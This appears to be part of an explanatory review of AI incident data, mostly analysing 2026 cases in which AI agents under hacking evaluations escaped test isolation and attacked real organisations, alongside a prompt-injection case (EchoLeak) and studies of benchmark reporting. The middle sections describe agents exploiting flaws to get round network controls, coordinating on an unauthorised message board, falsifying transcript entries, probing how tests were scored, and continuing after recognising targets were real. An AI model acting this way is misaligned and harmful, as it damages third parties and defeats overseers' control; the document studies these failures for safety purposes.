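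Developers mostly wrote about technical problems such as bias, safety failures and model limitations, which account for more than half of the recorded harms. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which account for less than 15 per cent of those harms. Neither group paid much attention to fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues say that malicious use and misinformation make up the largest share of incidents. Both this claim and the figure for technical problems can be correct only if Rao and colleagues compared categories one at a time or put some incidents in more than one category.

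The gap is real, but it does not necessarily mean that developers are unaware of the risks. Someone who shares a small model for sorting product reviews has no reason to warn about fake videos of politicians, while the incidents often involve well-known commercial products or unidentified tools. The AIID contains what journalists and editors chose to record, so its figure of 15 per cent for researchers' concerns may be low partly because a gradual loss of human agency seldom makes the news. A fairer test would check whether the developers of the models involved in the incidents had warned of what went wrong.

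### What engineers' records add

In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) examined 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool that finds documents and a language model that writes an answer from them. They took 97 incidents from public records of open-source projects and 53 from anonymous companies. They included only incidents that had a documented root cause and had either affected users or alerted the engineer on duty. Like the 385 agent faults in Shah and colleagues' study, these incidents come with an explanation from someone who could look inside the system.

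Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes and grouped these by where the failure started:

- 38 in retrieval, where the system searches for information
- 31 in generation, where the model writes its answer
- 29 in tools that the system uses
- 28 in orchestration, which coordinates the components
- 24 in integration, where data passes from one component to another

Paul and Nandy found that 51 per cent of the incidents involved silent failures, in which every routine check passes but the output is wrong. Engineers took an average of 4.2 days to detect silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, an automatic job re-indexed the documents with a new embedding model but left the old one to process users' questions. The document and question embeddings no longer matched, so the search returned irrelevant documents. The language model wrote fluent answers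 from them for nine days, until a user complained.

Knowing the cause of a failure also lets researchers test a remedy, which they couldn't do from a news story that says only that a chatbot gave a wrong answer. Paul and Nandy built a system with six components, deliberately introduced each of the 23 faults, and ran each test 100 times with and without a possible safeguard. One safeguard, which cuts off a component that keeps failing, reduced the average spread of a fault from 3.8 components to 0.4. This is much better evidence than a list of recommendations, though it comes from a single test system.

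The study has weaknesses. The two coders' kappa of 0.84 is high, but they calculated it after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it does not show how well they agreed independently. The requirement for a documented cause excludes failures that nobody managed to explain. At least one example can't be right as written. It describes a threshold that changes from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and then fails an equality test, but the programming languages involved normally store those two numbers identically. Readers cannot check the other examples because the anonymous company reports are not public.

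Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) had more complete records for *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. The three, who work at Microsoft, studied all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models for customers. They could use the company's incident system, its engineers' written reviews and the software's logs.

| Root cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
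| The engine that runs the models, such as timeouts or exhausted memory | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure, such as faulty machines | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% |
| Operations, such as badly set alerts | 6 | 4% |

To test the labels, engineers relabelled 31 of the incidents and agreed with the first labels about 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. But the engineers gave each incident only one root cause, choosing whichever factor appeared first in the summary when several contributed. This probably hides some problems. Automatic monitoring missed 41 of the 156 incidents, yet only six are under operations, the category that includes missing data and badly set alerts. Allowing several factors per incident might have shown that poor monitoring was much more common.

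These studies contain detail about technical faults but little about the harm that followed, which is the opposite of the gap in the news-based studies. Microsoft's engineers know that a request timed out, but their paper doesn't show whether the customer was a hospital or a games company. Paul and Nandy can explain nine days of wrong answers but don't know whether anybody acted on one. A reader of the AIID may know the victim's name and the amount of money lost, but not which component failed. Since hardly any incidents appear in both kinds of record, nobody can yet say which technical faults cause the most harm.

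Richards and colleagues point to a 2022 study by Carl Macrae of the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's culture. He could do this largely because transport authorities had investigated the crash and published detailed reports, but most AI incidents get no such investigation.

Companies have a strong reason not to share their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a frank written account of what went wrong may later help someone sue the company that wrote it. McGregor founded the AIID and had hoped that companies and governments would contribute to a shared pool of data, but after eight years they mostly have not. He suggests that companies should at least have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements internally, which would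 make products safer but give outsiders nothing more to read. He also suggests that governments begin by collecting security incidents, for which they already have established methods.

### A framework for investigating AI agents

Ezell and colleagues divide their scheme into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and they list the records an investigator would need to apply it. System factors include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (ordinary software that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors include an unclear task, web pages containing malicious instructions and excessive access to tools.

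Cognitive errors are closest to the incident. The agent may miss or misunderstand something, choose badly or carry out its choice incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use these terms to describe the agent's behaviour without assuming that it thinks like a person.

An investigator needs three kinds of record to identify the factors. Activity logs show each component's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model wrote before acting. System documentation shows how the developer trained the agent and what the developer has changed since. Tool records show what the agent could access and what it did with that access.

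Ezell and colleagues briefly apply the framework to EchoLeak. The table extends their analysis to more of the framework's factors and shows how little can be determined from the public accounts.

| Factor | What is publicly known | Settled? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | The filters stopped neither the malicious email nor the outgoing data | Partly. The reason they failed is unknown | Logs from each filter, and the design before and after the fix |
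| System: training and system prompt | Nothing specific | No | Training records and the system prompt |
| Context: information | The attacker's email was in an inbox that Copilot could read | Partly. It is unclear which other emails would have worked | The full text that Copilot received |
| Context: tools | Copilot could reach confidential data | Partly. It may or may not have needed that access | A list of its permissions and the task's requirements |
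| Context: task | A user had begun an ordinary interaction | No. The request may have made the attack easier | The user's prompt |
| Cognitive: understanding or decision | Copilot followed the hidden instructions | No | Copilot's written reasoning and intermediate steps |

The last row matters most for choosing a remedy. If Copilot mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, clearly marking text from emails as untrusted might help. If it distinguished the two and followed the attacker's anyway, better marking would do little, and the developer would have to change how the model responds to such instructions. Someone coding EchoLeak from public sources would have to guess which of these happened, and a percentage based on a hundred such guesses would be worthless, however impressive it looked.

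Even complete logs might not settle the question, since a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The logs may also no longer exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. Investigators who learn of an incident from a newspaper two months later may well find that the logs have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent has risky access, for example to a bank account, but companies would then store more private information about users.

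### Why yearly counts do not give a failure rate

Recorded AI incidents can rise while the failure rate falls. Suppose AI agents carry out a million tasks one year and fail 1,000 times, and the press reports 50 of the failures. The next year they carry out ten million tasks and fail 5,000 times, and the press reports 200. Recorded incidents have quadrupled, but the failure rate has halved, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. To calculate the rate from recorded incidents, a reviewer needs the number of tasks and the share of failures that people report, and no public collection has either.

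Kumar and colleagues compare their registry with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of safety problems from people in aviation. Like the registry, NASA combines several reports of one event into a single incident. It warns that the reports cannot show how often such events happen or establish a reliable trend. Even in aviation, where authorities know roughly how many flights there are, dividing voluntary reports by flights would not give a failure rate, because the number of reports also depends on how willing people are to send them.

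The share of the registry's records that involve actual harm also depends largely on who reports the events. Only five of the 285 records from security researchers' disclosures and demonstrations involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from real attacks and from failures without an attacker. As with targeted inspections, a change in the mix of sources can therefore change the overall share of records involving harm even if agents are no safer.

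The same problem can create a false pattern within a single year. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, harm occurred in 8 per cent of those involving simple assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems. It would be easy to conclude that autonomy makes agents about seven times as dangerous. But Kumar and colleagues also publish the figures by type of record:

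| Type of record | Assistants: harm | Fully autonomous: harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks and failures without an attacker | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| Researchers' disclosures and demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| All | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The two kinds of system are almost the same in the first row, and the second row contains only three harmful cases. Most of the overall difference arises because researchers have published many more demonstrations against assistants. Autonomous agents may still be more dangerous, but these records can't show it.

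Dividing the number of incidents by the wrong total does not show how often AI fails. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more media attention. That share would fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits, even if the number of failures stayed the same.

The registry is more useful for questions that don't need a rate, such as whether a set of tests leaves out a kind of failure. Even a few well-documented cases would be enough to show that. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests for AI agents. In every test, an attacker hides instructions in the information that an agent receives. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as an agent deleting files, and 87 of them caused actual harm. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would miss this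 kind of failure.

Companies that run AI services can calculate how often a fault occurs because they count every request. Ranganathan and colleagues report that for one Microsoft customer, a type of timeout fell from 2.72 per cent of requests in February 2025 to 0.47 per cent in March, after engineers changed how the service handled long requests. They chose this customer as an illustration and had no comparison group, so the change may not explain the whole drop.

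## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 have in common?

In the summer of 2026, outsiders got detailed accounts of serious AI failures from the people who ran the systems. News-based collections usually lack such accounts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) all acknowledged that AI agents had acted against real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. In these tests, an agent is supposed to break into a practice target and leave everything else alone.

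The comparison below covers seven of these incidents: one at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, one at Meta and one at AISI. As in any synthesis, the total depends on what is counted. The seven incidents come from four organisations, and the AISI incident alone involved ten runs, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task.

### The incidents side by side

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. They got out to the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they reached internal systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to its later technical report, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

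That announcement led Anthropic to search its old tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which versions of its Claude model reached the systems of real organisations. All three happened in test environments from an outside company, Irregular. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

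Meta's case came out in a press report, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on unnamed sources. Meta then confirmed it to Fortune (2026). AISI's case is different because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

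| | OpenAI | Anthropic: first three | Anthropic: fourth | Meta | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Anthropic, in Irregular's environments | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Irregular, for Meta | AISI |
| Assumption that failed | Agents could install software but not reach the internet or one another | The tests had no internet access | The test had no internet access | The test had no internet access | Agents would use the internet only to fetch tools |
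| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, searching old runs | Anthropic, gathering records | Unknown | AISI's security team |
| Time to detection | Hugging Face: within five days. OpenAI: nine days to make the link | Roughly three months for the earliest | About seven months | Unknown | Three days at most |
| Detection to disclosure | One day after making the link | Six days | Unknown; found in August, disclosed after 31 August | Unknown; confirmed on 6 August | Seven days |
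| Evidence available to outsiders | Reports by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face | Company reports and one redacted transcript | A short description | A short statement and press reports | A summary and a technical report |
| Stated cause | Software flaws, cheating, persistence, and agents influencing one another | At first a misconfiguration; later also faults in the models' behaviour | A misconfiguration; behaviour not yet studied in depth | A misconfiguration by Irregular | Persistent agents, hard or faulty tasks, open internet access, weak monitoring, no explicit limits |

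Most of the unknowns concern Meta's incident. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, calls the company's statement brief and vague. Even the outcome is unclear. One of Mann's sources said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. The OECD's monitor appears to have two entries for the case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) does not mention any damage. Someone tallying the monitor's entries could easily count one breach twice and give it two levels of severity.

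The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. One reason is that Anthropic searched for incidents because of OpenAI's announcement. The incidents date from January to late July, so the timing of the announcements mostly reflects when people started looking.

Only AISI caught its agents during the runs, through general security monitoring rather than a system for watching the test. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations affected by its incidents by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no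 need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the affected service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

This sequence is good evidence of a systematic failure within OpenAI. The security team removed particular routes, but not whatever made the agents look for routes. The leaders in charge of the July response also did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although other staff had already seen them.

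### Was it a single configuration problem?

The simplest explanation for the incidents, that someone left the internet connected, fits five of the seven. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said its case resembled those at other companies. *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Irregular linked the Meta case to the same evaluation problem.

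That explanation does not fit the other two incidents. OpenAI had controls that should have kept its agents off the internet, but the agents got around them by exploiting previously unknown flaws. AISI had deliberately allowed an internet connection. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said the incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from its own.

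In all seven incidents the agent had a path to the internet. The way the cases were selected guarantees this, because an agent without such a path could not have acted against an outside organisation. The path also can't be the whole explanation, since agents had one in all 122 of AISI's runs and took no unsanctioned action in 112 of them.

The remedies differ too. Checking the network settings before each test would probably have prevented the five incidents in Irregular's environments. It would not have revealed the unknown flaws at OpenAI, and it would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where the settings were as the staff intended.

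### Why did the agents use the connection?

Alternatively, isolation may have failed in several ways, and the agents may have left the test environment because of something else the tests shared. The best candidate is a task that the agent could not complete as intended.

The strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident, about 4.2 times their share of ExploitGym. Agents stuck on a task also run for longer, which gives them more time to find a message board, so the figures don't show whether frustration or the extra time led them there. Either way, removing these tasks would probably have kept many agents off the board.

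In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, Claude also looked for alternatives after it had trouble reaching the practice target. In some AISI runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. But the agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had all the instructions it needed, so the task did not have to be impossible for this to happen. No public information shows whether Meta's agent was stuck.

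The incidents also had missing safeguards in common. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later tested the filters from one of its released models and found that they would have blocked its first three incidents. The lack of filters therefore helps explain why nothing stopped the agents, but it explains less about why they went outside their test environments, since testers routinely switch off the filters and most runs end without an incident.

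Unclear instructions look like a cause of Anthropic's and AISI's incidents, but not of OpenAI's. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems Claude could attack, and AISI had not told its agents to avoid targeting real people. Anthropic thought it likely that clearer limits would have prevented its incidents. But OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified weakness in the practice target, and they put enormous effort into getting round that limit. This case shows that clearer instructions, though they may well help, are not enough.

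### When the stated cause changes

A reviewer coding Anthropic's report of 30 July would have put its incidents under "configuration". Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a failure to make a model behave as its developer intends). The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and in its written reasoning Claude repeatedly treated real systems as part of the exercise.

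Anthropic then repeated parts of the incidents under different conditions, which no hospital can do after a death. Its researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly affected Claude Mythos 5's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but had assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it continued much less often.

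Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also admitted that its claims in July about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied only on what Claude had written. The open connection is still a contributing factor in all four incidents, but it is no longer the only one.

The repeated runs also weakened the evidence that more advanced models behave better. In July Anthropic had noted that only the newest of the three models stopped after recognising that its target was real. It said this was consistent with such a trend, but warned that three incidents were not enough to establish one. When the researchers restarted that model, it went on attacking in most of the runs, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

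Meta's public explanation is still at the stage Anthropic's had reached in July. Meta attributes the incident to a supplier's misconfiguration, and reviewers may look no further because the cause is familiar and the remedy obvious. The model in Meta's case may have behaved much as Claude did, or quite differently. A reviewer should date each stated cause, use the latest version, and mark causes that nobody has yet examined. Otherwise Meta's case will seem purely technical only because outsiders know less about it.

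CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security. The company found that training had rewarded attempts to probe the test systems, and that these attempts became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. Anthropic also found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on. The two companies may therefore have similar problems with different origins.

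### Why five cases from one evaluator are not five independent cases

If an evaluator gives five customers copies of the same test environment, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it left the internet connected in the original, there is also a 10 per cent chance that all five copies are connected. If five evaluators had each built their own environment, with the same chance of a mistake, all five would be connected only once in 100,000 times. Five failures would therefore be strong evidence of carelessness across the industry if the environments were built separately, but they might all come from one person's mistake if the environments were copied.

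Five of the seven incidents happened in Irregular's environments. Nobody has published enough detail to show whether all five had the same faulty setting, but Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access, and Anthropic's four incidents date back to January. The five incidents are therefore weak evidence about how well AI developers in general isolate their tests. For that question, it would be fairer to count them as little more than one case, leaving about three independent cases rather than seven.

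The same dependence is the most useful finding when the goal is to find a common cause, because a shared supplier can be one, like the hospital steriliser whose fault appeared on forty incident forms. If a company supplies tests to several developers, one mistake can expose all of them, and correcting it can protect them all. Each developer alone might see an isolated slip, and only someone who reads the reports together would notice that the slips had the same source.

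To be sure that Irregular's environments were unusually risky, a reviewer would also need to know what share of Anthropic's tests ran in them. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened there, but Anthropic has not disclosed that share. If it was 90 per cent, all four would fall there by chance about two times in three (0.9^4 = 0.66). If it was 20 per cent, that would happen about once in 600 times. These figures assume that the four incidents were independent, which they probably were not. It would also help to know how many of Irregular's tests for other customers had an open connection and ended without trouble.

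The cases share models as well as an evaluator. Claude Mythos 5 was involved in one of Anthropic's incidents and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI found. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the Hugging Face incident and took the other two. So AISI's findings are not fully independent of the companies', even though AISI designed its own test.

Neither a bad model nor a bad environment explains all of the cases by itself. Four different Claude models attacked real systems in Irregular's environments, and Mythos 5 also misbehaved in an environment where AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

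### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, but the difference is almost no evidence of whose tests or models were more dangerous.

The two denominators measure different things. Anthropic counted runs, on many different tasks, in which Claude could have obtained internet access. AISI counted attempts at one difficult challenge, all with internet access. Anthropic has not published how many of its runs combined a live connection with a task that Claude could not complete. If there were only 1,000, its six cases would be 0.6 per cent of them.

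The numerators differ too. Anthropic counted runs that got into somebody else's systems. AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, including failed attempts, and the most serious attempts it recorded did fail. Under Anthropic's definition, AISI would probably have counted far fewer than ten runs.

AISI could also look more closely than Anthropic. Its staff combined automated scanning with expert reading of 122 runs, while Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search more than a thousand times as many. That search missed a set of runs with internet access, including the one that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe.

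The larger search is reassuring about what else Anthropic might have missed, though the model doing the checking shares Claude's blind spots. It doesn't give a useful incident rate, because its total of 481 million includes training records and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. The added records make this rate look almost 3,000 times lower than in the first search, even though the agents are no safer.

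The models differed widely, which AISI's average does not show. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had tested Mythos 5 less often, the overall figure would have been lower than 8.2 per cent. The nine runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The usual confidence intervals would therefore make the 21 per cent look more precise than it is.

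To compare models fairly, testers need to give them the same task and access, and apply the same definition of misbehaviour. Anthropic came close when it built a simulated version of one incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the newer models behave better in this situation. It does not show how often they would attack a real company, because they acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

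### What METR could see

Most of the evidence so far comes from organisations describing their own failures. The main exception is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

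OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 had used the board and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, the 700 would be 3.5 per cent. METR's transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so they don't show how the others behaved.

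The choice of transcripts mattered even within this group. At first METR had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they showed a lot of intrusion and little else. METR raised the problem, and OpenAI later supplied a much larger set, selected by whether an agent had used the board. METR then traced 100 random messages and estimated that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But parts of most transcripts were missing, so METR believed it had only a little over 90 per cent of those agents' activity there. It substantially revised its report after each new set of data.

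OpenAI controlled the boundaries of the investigation. METR agreed to examine seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the first message boards in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour arose in training, and how well OpenAI had responded. METR could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or rerun the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal important to its conclusions.

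METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It still stands by its conclusions.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Any large synthesis can suffer from software errors, but this software had also taken part in the incident. It missed data, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and once described a plainly deceptive action too charitably. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The ones METR found were all small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

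Despite these limits, it is certain that the agents communicated and worked together, because thousands of their messages still exist and OpenAI's own investigation found the same. AISI also saw agents leaving messages for one another. But the agents in all of Anthropic's incidents worked alone, so cooperation was not a common cause, although it made OpenAI's incident larger.

The evidence for the link with impossible tasks is stronger. METR inferred the link from the agents' behaviour, OpenAI supported it with a count of unsolved tasks, and AISI and Anthropic saw something similar in tests that they did not share with OpenAI. The link would still hold even if METR's software had misread many individual transcripts.

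There is also good evidence that some agents carried on after recognising that an action was outside their task. METR quotes or paraphrases OpenAI's agents discussing this, and Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as a real company. AISI says its evidence about what the agents understood is mixed. The evidence therefore supports this finding for some agents in at least two of the organisations, not for all seven incidents.

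The agents' motives are less certain. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data, and OpenAI's August account still gives looking up solutions as a main reason for their behaviour. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The two explanations could lead to different remedies, since hiding the answers would not stop an agent that is trying to deceive the scorer. The messages support METR's conclusion in detail, but the software that selected and summarised them may have influenced that conclusion. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass without solving the task as intended.

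METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response, so it can't confirm the finding about late detection, which depends on OpenAI's own timeline. The finding is still credible, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI made the connection, and a company has little to gain by inventing warnings that it failed to act on.

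## What do third-party evaluations of AI systems show when read together?

METR's investigators went to OpenAI because something had gone wrong, but most outside assessments of AI systems aren't prompted by an incident. Evaluators test a model or read a developer's safety plans, and like inspectors, they can also report on systems that passed. A collection of evaluations can therefore include the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate, which collections of AI incidents lack.

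There are two ways to synthesise evaluations. One is to combine their results to learn about the models, for example whether they are getting better at hacking. The other is to study the evaluations themselves: who carried them out, what they covered and how much they published. Combining results is much harder, and studies of the evaluations themselves help explain why.

### Who reports the scores?

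A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers, universities and leaderboard websites publish benchmark scores in many formats. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) brought these scores into one database. On 4 June 2026, the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark. That party was usually someone other than the model's developer. Developer-only results were most common for benchmarks of AI agents, at 15 per cent, and made up less than 1 per cent for safety benchmarks.

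The 98.2 per cent figure also depends heavily on obscure models, so although it describes the database fairly, it is a poor guide to how much outside checking the best-known models receive. The average model in the database has results on fewer than nine benchmarks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 has results on 118, from 19 organisations. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, 41 per cent of the 401 models had scores from at least two organisations.

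When several organisations do test the same model, they often report different scores. Three of them reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent. Reuel and colleagues give two figures for how often scores differ by more than their 5 per cent threshold, 7.2 per cent and 51.9 per cent, and present them as equivalent even though they have different denominators. The first is a share of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporter. But the database contains only 181 groups of scores in which different organisations used the same metric, so most of the 900 had no comparable scores and were apparently counted as having no disagreement. The second is the share of the 181 groups that disagreed (94 of them), and is probably the more useful figure for readers. Some of those disagreements may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't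 allow for a model answering differently each time.

### Matching the records

The researchers first had to recognise that "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" could refer to the same model before they could find two scores for it. Their software splits each record into single results, so a report with five benchmark scores and an average becomes six entries. It marks the average so that nobody counts it as a sixth benchmark. It then removes differences in capitals and punctuation and looks up each name in a table of known aliases. If that fails, it removes common suffixes, using a short list, and tries again. Names that still don't match stay in the database under their original spelling for a person to review.

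The researchers checked a random sample of 200 names of each type by hand. The software was right for 98.3 per cent of models, 86.7 per cent of metrics and 77.4 per cent of benchmarks. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had refined the matching rules on the same data.

The software can wrongly treat one benchmark as two, which hides the fact that two organisations reported on it, or treat two benchmarks as one, which creates a false disagreement. It can make the same errors with models. Hugging Face reported an MMLU-Pro score of 20.9 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.2, and Arcadia Impact, another evaluator, reported 61.8 per cent. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so both scores may be correct, for different models.

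Matching errors could hardly overturn the main finding, though. If every error hid a second report, and errors affected each report independently, the database would show about 58 per cent of the combinations that really have two reporters ((0.983 × 0.774)² = 0.58). The true share with several reporters would then be about 3 per cent instead of 1.8, which is still very low. Matching errors matter more for the disagreements, because there are only 94 of them and a few dozen false matches would change the results.

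### What does a missing field mean?

To repeat a test, an evaluator needs at least the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, and their maximum length. At least one of the required settings was missing for 96.5 per cent of results. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the database had reports from both the developer and an outsider. On average, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

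This is good evidence that readers of the database can't repeat the tests, but weaker evidence about the evaluators, because a blank is ambiguous, like a zero in the Korean railway codebook. The evaluator may never have recorded the setting, may have published it somewhere the software did not search, or may have tested a model that doesn't let users choose a temperature. The gap between developers and outsiders may partly reflect how their results reached the database. Outsiders often use evaluation software that records settings automatically, while developers tend to publish a table of scores in an announcement.

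Blanks in the data on benchmarks' own documentation can be misleading. The median benchmark had 10.7 per cent of the expected information, or three of 28 fields. But most of the fields come from summaries that another program writes, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a summary. Among the benchmarks used on GPT-5, those with a summary averaged 93 per cent and the others 11 per cent. The median is therefore low mainly because the program had not yet covered most benchmarks, and it doesn't show how well their creators documented them.

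A report can fill in every field and still describe a badly designed test. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of quality.

### Reporting on social impacts

Much the same group of researchers had already studied a narrower question by reading the reports themselves. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues looked for information on seven subjects:

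- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The study covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It excludes joint evaluations by developers and bodies such as AISI and METR, which mostly concern other risks, so it can't show how well anyone tests for dangerous capabilities.

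The researchers scored how well each report covered each subject, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results in context. Two people independently scored 390 items to check agreement. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64.

This comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on privacy was in the sample because it evaluated privacy. It can't have received zeros for the other six subjects, since a perfect score on one and zeros on six would average only 0.43. Developers' reports did receive a zero for every subject they left out.

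Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators. The average score on this subject was about 0.12 across all 186 reports, but about 1.5 among those 15. Developers who covered the subject still gave less detail than the typical third party, but more than half of the gap between developers and third parties came from developers who said nothing about it. A standard template might help developers whose reports are vague, but those that publish nothing on the subject may need a legal duty or some other reason to report.

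Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting had declined, especially on environmental costs and bias. Combining their quarterly averages by year gives these scores:

| Year | Release reports | Environmental costs | Bias | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
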